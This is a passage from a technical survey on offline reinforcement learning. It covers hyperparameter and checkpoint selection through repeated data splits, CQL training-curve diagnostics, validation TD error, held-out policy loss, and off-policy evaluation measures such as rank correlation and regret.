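
Nie and colleagues built a pipeline on repeated splitting. It selects an algorithm together with its hyperparameters, rather than an already trained policy, so the final policy can still learn from the whole log:

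1. List the candidates, each an algorithm with a full set of hyperparameters. Choose an off-policy evaluation method and a number of splits, K.
2. Put a random half of the trajectories into a training set and the other half into a validation set.
3. Train every candidate on the training half, and estimate the return of its policy on the validation half.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are K splits, and average each candidate's K estimates.
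5. Retrain the candidate with the highest average on the whole log, and deploy the resulting policy.

The largest of their experiments had 540 candidates. With K = 5, the pipeline needs 2,701 training runs, while a single split needs 540.

The more familiar method, cross-validation, divides the log into separate folds and uses each fold once for validation. Using more folds makes each validation set smaller, but off-policy evaluation needs validation data that cover what the candidate would do. Random halves from different splits can overlap, so the validation set stays the same size however often the split is repeated. Cross-validation with one trajectory per fold cannot rank candidates using weighted importance sampling, which reweights logged returns by how likely the candidate was to take the logged actions. With only one trajectory, the weight cancels out and every candidate gets the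 same score.

To prove that a single split can fail, Nie and colleagues constructed a row of six states with a small reward at the near end and a large one at the far end. An agent reaches the large reward only by moving forward at every step. A random behavior policy does this in 1 of 64 episodes, so a log of 200 episodes contains about three successes. The candidates are planners that look from one to six steps ahead, and only the six-step planner can find the large reward. That planner needs a success in the training half to learn from and another in the validation half to score well. All three successes fall in the same half 24.6% of the time, and the selected planner then collects only the small reward. With an 80/20 split, the failure rate is about 52%. Averaging over many equal splits selects the six-step planner with probability approaching 1, because most splits put successes in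 both halves.

The table shows the true returns that Nie and colleagues measured in simulation. They retrained each method's choice on the full log, so the differences come from selection alone. The last column shows the best return that any selection method could have achieved with the same candidates. Returns are on different scales in different tasks.

| Task | 2-fold cross-validation | 5-fold cross-validation | Five random splits | Best candidate |
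|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, 200 patients | −10.26 | −20.32 | −7.85 | −1.94 |
| Sepsis with hidden variables, 1,000 patients | 0.74 | −1.92 | 6.75 | 7.86 |
| Tutoring program, 200 students | 1.34 | 1.19 | 1.38 | 1.43 |
| Robot arm, placing a can | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Two robot arms, moving an object | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Hopper, random data | 325 | 325 | 325 | 325 |
| Hopper, medium data | 1,228 | 1,305 | 1,305 | 1,393 |
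| Hopper, medium and expert data | 2,530 | 2,530 | 3,658 | 3,658 |

Five random splits did at least as well as cross-validation in every row, but much better in only about half of them. The Hopper rows are also an easy test because they involved only four candidates. The sepsis task with 1,000 patients had 540 candidates, and the pipeline came close to the best of them. Selecting with a single split in that task led to many different candidates, including many poor ones. The advantage of repeated splitting shrank as the number of simulated patients grew from 200 to 5,000, but did not disappear.

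Most candidates also achieved higher true returns after retraining on the whole log than after training on half of it, especially on the smallest datasets and the robot tasks.

The pipeline can select a poor policy if its evaluation method is inaccurate. In the same sepsis task, weighted importance sampling led to a policy with a return of 6.75. When Nie and colleagues replaced it with each of eight versions of fitted Q evaluation (FQE), which learns a Q-function for each candidate policy, the returns ranged from −75.54 to 2.84. FQE assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the future, and the hidden variables in this task violate that assumption.

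Retraining on the full log leaves no held-out data to evaluate the final policy. It also assumes that the best settings for half the log are still good for all of it. This is plausible when the two sizes are close, but the best settings do change with the amount of data. For the 5,000-patient log, Nie and colleagues found their networks of 32 to 128 units too small and added networks with two layers of up to 1,024 units.

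### The settings and what they trade off

Candidates usually differ in network size, normalization, learning rate, number of gradient steps, strength of the conservative regularizer and discount factor. *A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning (2025)* defines a method as an algorithm plus a fixed range for each hyperparameter that stays the same across datasets. Fixing the ranges in advance is also sensible for practitioners because it keeps them from extending the search until some candidate looks good by chance.

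A wider or deeper network can represent more complicated value functions, but it is often harder to train. In *TQL*, Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) enlarged Q-functions built from transformers, which use learned attention weights to decide how much each part of the input matters. In one case, the average success rate fell from 46% to 6% as the network grew, because the attention weights collapsed onto a few inputs. With a loss term that kept the weights spread out, performance instead improved by up to 43% from the smallest network to the largest. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) reports that increasing depth from 4 to 64 layers sharply lowered offline performance in two of three environments and slightly raised it in the third. Three hidden layers had become a common choice by the time of *Revisiting the Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023),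 which introduced the ReBRAC algorithm.

Layer normalization rescales a layer's outputs for each input, which limits how large the features can become on unfamiliar actions. ReBRAC applies it between the layers of the Q-network. *Optimistic Critic Reconstruction and Constrained Fine-Tuning for General Offline-to-Online RL* (2024) cites earlier evidence that it prevents divergence in offline training without introducing a harmful bias. Layer normalization is therefore a reasonable default, and a small search can leave it on.

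The learning rate and the number of gradient steps together determine how far training goes. Low values risk underfitting, while high values can lead the network to fit its own overestimates. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) recommends smaller learning rates for this reason. Varying the number of steps takes less computation than varying the other settings, because checkpoints saved at regular intervals during one long run can each serve as a candidate.

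A weak conservative regularizer lets the policy choose actions whose values are overestimated, while a strong one keeps the policy close to the behavior policy, including its mistakes. The best strength depends on the data. *Adaptive Scaling of Policy Constraints for Offline Reinforcement Learning (2025)* lists ReBRAC's best penalties for each dataset. In Hopper, the best penalty on the policy was 0.001 for data from a random policy and 0.1 for expert data, which makes sense because imitation is more useful when the data come from an expert. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* describes a similar pattern for penalties on a learned model's uncertain predictions. Heavy penalties significantly worsened results on six of eight low-quality datasets and barely affected those that contained expert data. A practitioner who knows the quality of the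 data can therefore narrow the range of strengths to try, though not to a single value.

The best discount factor γ depends on how far away the rewards are. A reward 500 steps away keeps 61% of its value if γ is 0.999 and less than 1% if γ is 0.99, so a long maze with one reward at the end needs the higher value. ReBRAC uses 0.999 for such mazes and 0.99 elsewhere. But a higher γ also passes errors further back through the bootstrapped targets. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that learning with a lower discount factor is equivalent to a form of pessimism, in which the agent plans for the worst among a set of plausible models of the environment. Candidates may train with different discount factors, but the comparison should estimate all their returns with the same one so that the estimates are on the same scale.

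Trying three values for each of seven settings gives 2,187 combinations, and training each combination on five splits takes 10,935 runs. Few practitioners can do that many, so they need to know which settings have the most influence.

### How much the settings matter

In the largest study of this question, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), Omi, Bae and colleagues trained 162,864 policies with ten algorithms on 114 datasets, using nearly a million GPU-hours. Half of the datasets involved continuous control, such as simulated robots and mazes, and half were Atari games. Five of the algorithms ran only on the continuous tasks, and several of the ten imitate the logged behavior rather than learn values. For most combinations of algorithm and dataset, the researchers tried about 200 hyperparameter configurations, chosen partly at random and partly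 by a method that favors regions where earlier trials did well.

Every score comes from running the final policy for 100 episodes in the simulator. The study therefore measures how strongly results depend on the settings but does not test whether anyone could have picked the good ones from the log alone.

Omi and colleagues compared the spread of scores across configurations with the spread across random seeds, which change only the initial network and the order of the data. The spread across configurations was larger in 92% of 731 cells, and in 83% after they removed outlying configurations. Running one configuration with five seeds therefore gives little information about what an algorithm could achieve with better settings. Among the best 25% of configurations, however, the two spreads were about equal. This is encouraging for offline selection, because a method that reliably picks a configuration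 from the top quarter avoids most of the loss from poor settings, and the remaining differences between configurations are hardly larger than those between seeds.

On continuous control, most of the improvement in the best score came within the first 25 to 50 trials. The ranking of the algorithms took longer to stabilize, and it also depends on which datasets a benchmark includes, as discussed in the section on published scores. On Atari, the ranking became fairly stable after 10 to 25 trials, while the best score kept rising throughout the search.

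Simple probability makes the range of 25 to 50 trials plausible. In a purely random search, 25 trials include at least one of the best 5% of configurations 72% of the time, and 50 trials do so 92% of the time. However, offline selection may not identify the good configuration. An extra trial in a simulator can't lower the best score found so far, but an extra candidate in offline selection can lower the return of the chosen policy if its estimated return is too high and it displaces a better one. The range is therefore a guide to how many candidates are worth training, but it doesn't guarantee that an offline ranking will pick a good policy.

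### Which settings dominate

Omi and colleagues measured each hyperparameter's influence on each dataset by computing its rank correlation with the score, then its share of the total across hyperparameters. One to three settings usually dominated. For ReBRAC, the three most influential of nine settings accounted for a median of 86% of the total, compared with 33% if all nine had mattered equally. Part of that gap is expected from noise, because the three largest of nine noisy numbers always add up to more than a third of their sum, but 86% is far more than noise alone would likely produce.

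The most important setting varied with the algorithm and the dataset. In continuous control, it was the strength of the penalty on the policy for ReBRAC, the threshold of the conservative loss for CQL, and the discount factor for BCQ, which restricts the policy to actions close to the logged ones. On Atari, it was the learning rate for every algorithm, with a median share of 56% for CQL. For ACT, an imitation method that predicts short sequences of actions, the learning rate mattered most overall, but on several datasets it mattered less than the number of predicted actions the policy carries out before predicting again. Tuning only the learning rate may therefore miss the setting that matters most.

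A rank correlation detects only whether raising a setting consistently helps or hurts. If the best penalty lies in the middle of the range and both extremes are bad, the correlation can be close to zero even though the penalty matters a great deal. The study also fixed the number of gradient steps for each algorithm, at 500,000 for the value-based methods on continuous control, and did not vary the width of the networks in those methods. It therefore provides little evidence on how long training and network size, two of the main causes of overfitting in the previous section, affect value-based learning.

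### How far defaults replace the search

Omi and colleagues also tested whether settings found on some tasks work on others. For each algorithm, they pooled the best 10% of trials from every training environment and built one default configuration from the median of each numerical setting and the most common value of each categorical setting. They tested these defaults for six algorithms on 25 environments that they had not used to compute them.

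They summarized the results by the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the scores, on a scale where 0 is the return of a random policy and 1 is the average return in the dataset. The defaults of d3rlpy, a widely used software library, scored 0.47. The new defaults scored 0.70, and full tuning on each target task scored 0.93. The new defaults gave half the benefit of full tuning without evaluating any configurations on the target task.

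Transferred defaults seem to work because good values for a setting occupy broad regions that overlap between tasks. For each setting, Omi and colleagues marked out the region that contained 80% of the good values on a new task. The transferred default fell inside this region 61% to 83% of the time, depending on the algorithm, compared with 33% to 63% for the library's defaults. The test examined each setting separately, so it does not show whether the settings work well together, but the scores of the complete configurations suggest that they mostly do.

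For offline work, the half of the gain that the defaults recover is more dependable, because it requires no ranking of policies and so ranking errors cannot affect it. The other half came from tuning with simulator scores, and selecting settings from the log would probably recover only part of it. The transferred default should therefore be on every list of candidates, and a practitioner has reason to keep it unless another candidate looks clearly better across several splits. However, the held-out environments came from the same collection of simulated benchmarks, so the gain may be smaller for hospital records or other data unlike those benchmarks.

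Some researchers already limit their tuning. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) uses one configuration for each family of tasks, arguing that tuning for each dataset gives overly optimistic results when policies can't be tested online. *Yes, Q-learning Helps Offline In-Context RL* (2025) tunes on its largest dataset and reuses those settings on the others, while acknowledging that this may reduce performance.

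One compromise is to fix most settings and search only over the few whose best values depend on the data. In *ReBRAC-v2*, Tarasov and Katzschmann (2026) tried about 600 configurations on six tasks to choose a shared architecture, optimizer, training schedule and other settings. They then tuned only two coefficients, which control how closely the policy imitates the logged actions, on a grid of 16 combinations. Their method averaged 74.8 across ten categories of benchmark tasks, against 52.3 for the next best. The 16-combination grid is also small enough for Nie and colleagues' pipeline, which would need 81 training runs with five splits.

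The choice of algorithm is also a setting. No algorithm was best on every dataset that Omi and colleagues tested, so they trained a model to recommend three algorithms based on properties of a dataset, such as the length of its episodes and whether its behavior came from humans, scripts or trained policies. On families of environments that the model had not seen, its three suggestions included the best algorithm on 63% of datasets, compared with 47% for the three best algorithms overall. The average loss from trying only the suggested three was 0.03 on the same normalized scale, down from 0.09. Achieving that loss requires knowing which of the three did best, which the study determined by running their policies in the simulator.

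## Detecting overfitting and underfitting during training

Every training run produces losses and value estimates that a practitioner can plot without deploying the policy. These curves can show when to stop the run and what to change before the next one, but many runs continue for a fixed number of steps instead. According to *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), standard offline algorithms usually train this way and rarely validate, although they could do so on held-out data.

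The final checkpoint can perform much worse than an earlier one. In *BiGym 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of household tasks for a simulated humanoid robot, runs of the offline method DEAS averaged a 97.0% success rate at closing a dishwasher at their best checkpoints, but 27.2% at the end of training. *BiGym 2.0* identified the best checkpoints by running every checkpoint for 100 episodes. A practitioner who cannot run the policy during training needs another metric that changes direction when the success rate does.

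### The loss of conservative Q-learning

The most detailed rules for reading such curves come from the 2021 workflow of Kumar and colleagues. They built the rules around conservative Q-learning (CQL), a 2020 algorithm that trains a Q-network and a policy network together. The Q-network minimizes

α × [ average Q(s, a) over actions from μ − average Q(s, a) over logged actions ] + ½ × average of ( Q(s, a) − y )².

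The last term is the ordinary squared TD error, with the target y = r + γQ̄(s′, a′), where Q̄ is the target network and a′ is the current policy's action in the next state. The term in square brackets is the conservative regularizer, weighted by α. The distribution μ gives more probability to actions with high Q-values, and in practice its samples come from the current policy.

If the logged actions have an average value of 1 and the actions from μ have an average of 5, the regularizer is +4. Training lowers the values of the actions from μ and raises those of the logged actions. If the averages become 3 for the logged actions and −2 for the actions from μ, the regularizer is −5. A clearly negative value means that the Q-network no longer prefers unsupported actions, while a value near zero or above means that it may still prefer them.

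### Why the average Q-value rises and then falls

Kumar and colleagues track the average Q-value of the logged actions, the TD error and the regularizer during training. In a run that overfits, the average Q-value rises and then falls, while the regularizer becomes very low.

The rise is easy to explain, since Q-values start near zero and rewards gradually spread back to earlier states. The fall is more surprising, because the regularizer raises the values of logged actions. A version of CQL that uses a table instead of a network shows how it happens. Each update there performs the usual Bellman backup and then subtracts

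α × [ μ(a|s) / π_β(a|s) − 1 ],

where π_β is the behavior policy. Suppose that α is 1 and the learned policy always picks an action that the behavior policy took 10% of the time. That action loses 9 and every other action gains 1. The average over logged actions doesn't change, because 0.1 × (−9) + 0.9 × 1 = 0. But if the favored action had a value of 10 and the others 8, they now have 1 and 9. The best value in that state has dropped from 10 to 9, so the targets for the transitions that lead there drop too.

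For this table version, Kumar and colleagues prove that the average Q-value cannot fall while it is below the average discounted return of the log, which is the average reward per transition divided by 1 − γ. If one logged transition in 50 has a reward of 1, the rest have a reward of 0, and γ is 0.95, this return is 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4. They therefore interpret the peak as the point where training has found a policy better than the behavior policy, and the fall as the penalty pushing the learned policy back towards the behavior policy. The proof assumes that the policy maximizes the Q-function exactly at every update. With neural networks, the proof motivates the rule but doesn't guarantee that it holds.

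### The workflow as a decision procedure

Kumar and colleagues' guidelines amount to the following procedure:

1. Train with α = 1 for many more steps than seem necessary. Save checkpoints and record the three curves.
2. If the average Q-value rises and then falls while the regularizer is low, the run is overfitting. Select the latest checkpoint at the peak, or the next one if the policy network learns more slowly than the Q-network.
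3. To improve an overfitting run, retrain with dropout or an information bottleneck on the Q-network. If the average Q-value then levels off, any checkpoint on the plateau is acceptable.
4. If the average Q-value does not fall but the TD error or the regularizer is high, retrain with more capacity, such as a deeper policy network or the DR3 penalty on the Q-network's features. If the errors drop and the average Q-value still does not fall, the original run was underfitting.
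5. If the average Q-value keeps falling after step 3, lower α. If the regularizer stays high after step 4, raise α until the regularizer ends below zero, then return to step 2.

Dropout switches off random units during training. An information bottleneck makes the network output a mean and a variance for each feature and draw the feature's value at random from the distribution they define. A penalty pulls these distributions towards a standard normal, which limits how much detail about any single image the features can carry.

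The curves can also guide the choice of regularization strength. Kumar and colleagues tried four dropout rates from 0.01 to 0.4 and kept 0.2, because it stopped the fall in Q-values while leaving the regularizer clearly negative, ideally at −2 or lower. They chose the strength of an L2 penalty on the network's weights in the same way. Both changes made the policy better and more stable in simulation. An L1 penalty failed at all three strengths they tried, because it either did not stop the fall in Q-values or kept the regularizer from becoming negative.

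Step 4 requires judging whether the TD error is high. One way is to check whether a larger network lowers it, and another is to compare it with the range of possible returns. Kumar and colleagues trained CQL on a simulated pick-and-place task with up to 35 types of object. With 10 or more types, the TD error was between 1 and 2. Errors can accumulate over the horizon, 1 / (1 − γ) = 30, so the Q-values could be wrong by 30 to 60. Each step's reward was 0 or 1, so the returns of any two policies could differ by at most 30. The error in the Q-values could therefore hide any difference between policies, and they concluded that the runs were underfitting. A deeper policy network and the DR3 penalty improved the policies for 10, 20 and 35 types.

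The multiplication gives the worst case, in which all the errors have the same sign. It applies to the size of the error, so a reader whose software reports squared error should take the square root first.

### Tests on real robots

In simulation, Kumar and colleagues trained CQL on between 50 and 10,000 trajectories. Q-values rose and then fell with the smaller datasets, and the checkpoint at the peak performed nearly as well as the best checkpoint in the run. They also applied the workflow to two real robots without running any trials to tune its settings.

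A Sawyer robot arm was trained to put a lid on a pot and to open a drawer, using camera images and 100 logged trajectories for each task. With the default network, the Q-values did not fall, but the TD error and the regularizer were high, which indicated underfitting. Increasing the policy network from three convolutional layers to nine lowered both. The original policies succeeded in 0 of 12 trials on each task, and the new ones in 9 of 12 with the lid and 8 of 12 with the drawer. If the larger network had made no difference, gaps this large would occur in fewer than 1 in 500 experiments.

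A WidowX arm had to pick up an object and place it on a tray. Its log contained 200 trajectories from a noisy scripted policy that succeeded 35% of the time. The average Q-value rose and then fell, and the workflow selected the checkpoint at epoch 50, just after the peak. Kumar and colleagues also tested other checkpoints and a second run with an information bottleneck:

| Successes in nine trials | Epoch 50 | Epoch 75 | Epoch 100 | Epoch 200 |
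|---|---|---|---|---|
| CQL | 7 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| CQL with bottleneck | 3 | 8 | 7 | 7 |

The bottleneck stabilized the Q-values, and the later checkpoints all performed about equally well, so the exact stopping point mattered less. However, nine trials per checkpoint is a small sample. Two equally good checkpoints would show a gap as large as 7 versus 4 successes about a third of the time, and as large as 7 versus 2 about 6% of the time. The Sawyer results therefore support the workflow more strongly than the choice of epoch 50 does.

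### Setting the coefficient α

Kumar and colleagues used α = 1, a value from earlier work, in all their main experiments. In further simulations, they varied α from 0 to 50. Between 0.1 and 10, the average Q-value rose and fell as expected, and the checkpoint at the peak was among the best of its run. At 10 or 50, the policy often performed poorly throughout the run because it did little more than imitate the logged data. The information bottleneck improved performance at α = 0.1 and 2 but not at 10.

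Very small values of α fail differently. At α = 0, the Q-values grew without limit. At 0.01, the average Q-value was stable, which could be mistaken for a sign of healthy training, but the regularizer stayed near zero and the policy performed badly. A larger network did not lower the regularizer, so under step 5 the fix was to raise α. At 0.1 or 1, the regularizer reached about −5.

The rule for lowering α does not make clear when to stop, because the runs at 0.1, 1 and 2 also overfit. The regularizer can show when to stop, since it moves back towards zero when α becomes too small. Kumar and colleagues expect α to need tuning mainly when the data are very diverse or come from a narrow expert policy.

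*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives 1 to 10 as a common range for a fixed α, although 10 was too high on some of Kumar and colleagues' small datasets. The alternative is to adjust α automatically during training to keep the gap between the values of unsupported and logged actions near a threshold. The practitioner then has to choose the threshold, which was CQL's most influential setting on continuous control in Omi and colleagues' study.

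### Which algorithms the curve rules cover

These rules are specific to methods in which a penalty for leaving the data passes through the Bellman backup and so accumulates over future steps. These methods include CQL and BRAC-v, which subtracts a penalty from each target when the policy departs from an estimate of the behavior policy. The Q-network in BRAC-v does not include the penalty for the current step, so the quantity to track is Q(s, a) + β log π̂_β(a|s), where π̂_β is the estimated behavior policy and β is the penalty's weight. On a simulated drawer task with 100 trajectories, this quantity rose and then fell during training, and the checkpoint at its peak was close to the best. The policy's performance eventually fell to zero without dropout but stayed high with it.

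BCQ, BEAR, advantage-weighted regression and TD3+BC (which adds an imitation term to the policy's training) restrain the policy only at the current state. The Q-functions in these methods train much like those of online algorithms, so Kumar and colleagues do not expect the same shapes and designed no rules for them. Their argument also does not cover implicit Q-learning, because its Q-values contain no such penalty. Even for the methods the guidelines cover, the evidence is from 2021 and comes from a few manipulation tasks, and Kumar and colleagues call the guidelines heuristic.

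### TD error on held-out transitions

Validation TD error is available for any algorithm that learns a Q-function. The strongest case for it comes from *Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Regulating Overfitting* (Li, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), which investigates why online agents often get worse when they take more gradient steps per collected transition. Possible causes include poor exploration, a changing data distribution, overestimated out-of-distribution actions and overfitting.

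They separated these causes by replaying logs. First, they recorded the data from one successful run of soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard online algorithm, and fed them in the original order to new agents that had no influence on the data. More gradient steps still reduced performance, so poor exploration could not be the whole explanation. Next, they shuffled the log before replaying it, so that the distribution of the data stayed the same throughout training, and more gradient steps again reduced performance. They also measured how far the Q-values of the policy's own actions exceeded those of logged actions. On fish-swim, a task in which a simulated fish swims to a target, this gap hardly changed while performance declined. But the TD error on held-out transitions rose with the number of gradient steps, while the training TD error mostly fell.

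The comparison used each signal to choose among agents trained with 1, 3, 9 or 20 gradient steps per transition, then ranked the chosen agent by its true return, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Random choice would average 2.5.

| Signal used to choose | Rank on fish-swim | Average rank on seven tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Validation TD error | 1.36 | 1.61 |
| Training TD error | 2.44 | 1.70 |
| Bias of the Q-values against true returns | 2.22 | 1.70 |
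| Gap between policy's and logged actions | 2.28 | 1.82 |

Validation TD error was far better than the other signals on fish-swim, where they were barely better than chance. Fish-swim shows validation TD error at its best, because extra gradient steps did the most damage on that task. Across all seven tasks, it beat training TD error by only about 0.1, with standard errors of about 0.05 on each figure.

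Li and colleagues' online selection method, AVTD (automatic model selection using validation TD error), trains several agents with different regularizers on one shared replay buffer. The agent with the lowest validation TD error usually acts in the environment, but occasionally a randomly chosen agent does. After every ten episodes, AVTD collects one extra trajectory for the validation set. The shared buffer matters because TD errors grow with the size of the rewards an agent encounters. If each agent collected its own data, the one that had learned least could have the lowest error.

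On 13 simulated tasks, AVTD chose among five combinations of weight decay, layer normalization and dropout. Its average rank among seven methods was 3.15, compared with 3.60 for the best-ranked single combination, layer normalization with weight decay. AVTD closed 30% of the gap between weight decay alone, which Li and colleagues treated as the best individual regularizer, and an oracle that knew the best regularizer for each task. On fish-swim, selecting by training TD error picked the agent with no added regularization, which did worse. AVTD also chose a poor regularizer in acrobot-swingup, a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum.

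### Validation TD error on a fixed log

A purely offline learner cannot use AVTD as it stands, because the selected agent collects new data. Its candidates do share one log, but comparing them by TD error has other problems, covered in the section on Bellman error. Li and colleagues' replayed logs came from an agent that kept improving, so they probably contained more varied behavior than a log from a single fixed policy.

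A million gradient steps on 10,000 transitions is 100 steps per transition, five times the highest ratio Li and colleagues tested. *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably* (Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues, 2025) studied this ratio in online training with SAC and two newer algorithms, BRO and PQL. Overfitting increased with the ratio, and smaller batches substantially reduced it on several tasks. The best learning rate also fell as the ratio rose. High learning rates made the network's weights grow, which often accompanies a declining ability to fit new targets. A practitioner whose validation TD error climbs can try a smaller batch or a lower learning rate before adding a regularizer. Preston Fu and colleagues found that a wider network also helps. Both studies were online, and Rybkin and colleagues leave offline training to future work.

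A gap between training and validation TD error is harder to interpret than a gap between training and validation loss in supervised learning. *NormGym* (2026), which tests whether agents learn social norms, tracks TD error on two fixed sets of transitions, but the targets for those transitions change with each checkpoint's target network. According to its appendix, a widening gap deserves investigation but does not prove overfitting, and the scale of the Q-values also affects the TD error. If all Q-values and their errors double, for example, the squared TD error quadruples although the ranking of actions stays the same. Plotting the average Q-value next to the TD error makes such cases visible. Li and colleagues similarly describe validation TD error as an indicator of failure rather than direct evidence of overfitting.

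Other tests of signals from the Q-network give mixed results. *Overestimation, Overfitting, and Plasticity in Actor-Critic* (2024) found that the relation between such measures and the return differed between benchmark suites. *ANCHOR* (2026) examined agents trained offline and then online, whose performance often collapses early in online training. One of its measures was the share of states in which the current Q-network preferred the new policy's action but the Q-network at the end of online training preferred the old policy's. Even with the benefit of hindsight, this measure sometimes rose without a collapse, and some collapses occurred without a rise. The size of step-to-step changes in the Q-values was no more reliable.

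Disagreement between two Q-networks trained on the same data did better in *Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (2026). On held-out states from one simulated puzzle task, the study moved the logged action towards a random one in six steps and compared the Q-networks' predictions with returns from actual rollouts at each step. The rank correlation between disagreement and prediction error was 0.94. A second offline signal, the share of predicted returns above the 95th percentile of the log, reached 0.89. Both figures are consistent with a rank correlation over only six points, and all the measurements come from the end of training. They suggest that disagreement shows which actions' returns the Q-networks predict poorly, but not that it shows when to stop training.

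### Early stopping in practice

*Don't stop me now* (2026), a study of supervised learning, distinguishes two ways to use a validation curve. Patience-based early stopping ends training when the score has not improved for a set number of epochs. Post-hoc selection finishes the run and then picks the best checkpoint. Kumar and colleagues' peak rule works best as post-hoc selection, because a brief dip in the average Q-value can look the same as the start of a lasting fall. Continuing a run takes more computation but no new data, so offline practitioners can often do this.

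Some applied studies stop training at the epoch with the lowest TD error, as *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) did at epoch 50. Relying on TD error alone is risky because a Q-function that has not yet learned about distant rewards can have a low TD error, as in the long corridor described earlier. The chemotherapy study also plotted the average estimated value, which declined during training.

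A stopping time from one run may not suit another. *NFQ2.0* (2025) trained a modern version of neural fitted Q iteration on 134 logged episodes of balancing a pole on a cart. The data were sufficient to learn a very good policy, and the learning rate was a tenth of the original to reduce overfitting. Three runs differed only in their initial networks, yet two of them got visibly worse within 400 updates. Practitioners therefore need to monitor each seed separately. Justin Fu and colleagues' oracle experiments showed in 2019 that even perfect stopping has limits.

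Another option is to estimate the policy's return directly at each checkpoint. In *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), estimates from held-out episodes closely followed the true return through training, including its sudden drops, while estimates from the training episodes did not. The section on ranking by estimated return explains how such estimates work.

### Held-out policy loss

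One policy loss that is easy to validate is the average squared distance between the policy's action and the logged action in held-out states. *Importance of Empirical Sample Complexity Analysis for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) measured it on about two million held-out transitions from expert policies for simulated robots, using training sets that ranged from a million transitions down to 5,000. TD3+BC was usually the best offline method with a million transitions and the worst with 5,000, where its training loss was low but its held-out loss was high. In these tests, a lower held-out loss went with a higher true return. Park and colleagues found the same gap between training and held-out loss when advantage-weighted regression overfit.

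The close match between held-out loss and return depends on the data coming from an expert. When every logged action is good, a policy that stays close to the log is good too. In the same 2021 experiments, an online imitation method that could practice in the environment performed better than the offline methods despite a worse held-out loss. When the log is of mixed quality, a policy has to depart from the bad actions to improve on them, which raises the loss.

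*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) compared the held-out action error of 82 checkpoints with their success in 930 trials on a real robot arm, which had to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. The checkpoints came from four imitation learning methods, trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations. Within each method, checkpoints with lower error tended to succeed more often, but the number of demonstrations predicted success just as well. Among checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations, the error did not predict which would do better. Across methods, the ranking by error was nearly the reverse of the ranking by success. Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, had the lowest error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials. Part of the reversal arose because the methods' errors covered different numbers of future steps.

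The main reason was a failure that could not appear in the held-out data. In 96% of the Diffusion Policy trials, the arm never moved from its starting position. The arm in the demonstrations is always moving, except for a short pause at the start, and a policy that stays still matches that pause perfectly. Removing the pauses from the training data raised success from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70, but the held-out error became slightly worse. Among trials in which the arm did start, the error of SmolVLA, a pretrained model in the study, predicted success well (rank correlation −0.81).

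The choice of held-out measure makes a large difference to when training stops. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA train by repairing artificially corrupted actions. In Cowling's experiments, their training loss on held-out data rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error of the actions they produced stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest held-out loss would have ended every run after a tenth of its schedule, when the action error was up to 41% higher than at the end. Many recent offline reinforcement learning methods use similar policies, so the same caution applies to them. Cowling ran only the final checkpoints on the robot and did not test whether stopping at the lowest action error gives the highest success rate.

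*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) also favors held-out action error over the denoising loss for such policies. The study compared the error of the best of k sampled actions with the chance that at least one of k attempts at the task succeeds. The error reached its minimum before the success rate peaked, and the interval between the two grew with k, so stopping at the minimum may end training too early.

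## Ranking policies by their estimated return

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) estimates each candidate policy's return, and this estimate can replace validation performance. An OPE method can reweight the logged episodes, simulate new ones in a learned model of the environment, or learn the candidate's Q-function. Doubly robust methods combine reweighting with a learned value function. The methods differ greatly in how much computation they need and in how they fail.

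### Rank correlation and regret

Researchers test OPE methods in simulators, where they can run every candidate and measure its true return. For selection, the order of the estimates matters more than their accuracy. If every estimate is exactly 50 too high, the best candidate still ranks first. Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, therefore relied mainly on two measures that later studies also use.

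Spearman's rank correlation compares two orderings of the candidates, one by estimated return and one by true return. With K candidates and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (K (K² − 1)),

where d is the difference between a candidate's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the orders agree completely, 0 that they are unrelated, and −1 that one is the reverse of the other.

Regret@k is the gap in true return between the best of all candidates and the best of the k highest-ranked. It measures the loss to a practitioner who can test k policies in the real environment and keep the best one. Regret@1 is the loss when no such tests are possible.

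Suppose five candidates have true returns of 10, 9, 6, 3 and 0, and an OPE method ranks them in the order 9, 6, 10, 3, 0. The rank differences are 1, 1, 2, 0 and 0, so Spearman's ρ is 1 − 36/120 = 0.7. Regret@1 and regret@2 are both 1, and regret@3 is 0.

The two measures can also give very different results. If a method orders 100 candidates perfectly except that it puts the worst one at the top, ρ is still 0.94, but regret@1 is as large as it can be. Regret@2 is 0, so testing the top two policies would find the best one. Overestimation can cause this mistake by inflating the score of a single bad policy.

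### Weighted importance sampling

Importance sampling gives more weight to logged episodes that the candidate would have been likely to produce. The weight of an episode is a product with one ratio for each step:

w = [π(a₁|s₁) / π_β(a₁|s₁)] × [π(a₂|s₂) / π_β(a₂|s₂)] × …

Here π is the candidate and π_β the behavior policy. If m episodes of equal length have returns G₁ to Gₘ, the weighted importance sampling (WIS) estimate is

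(w₁G₁ + … + wₘGₘ) / (w₁ + … + wₘ).

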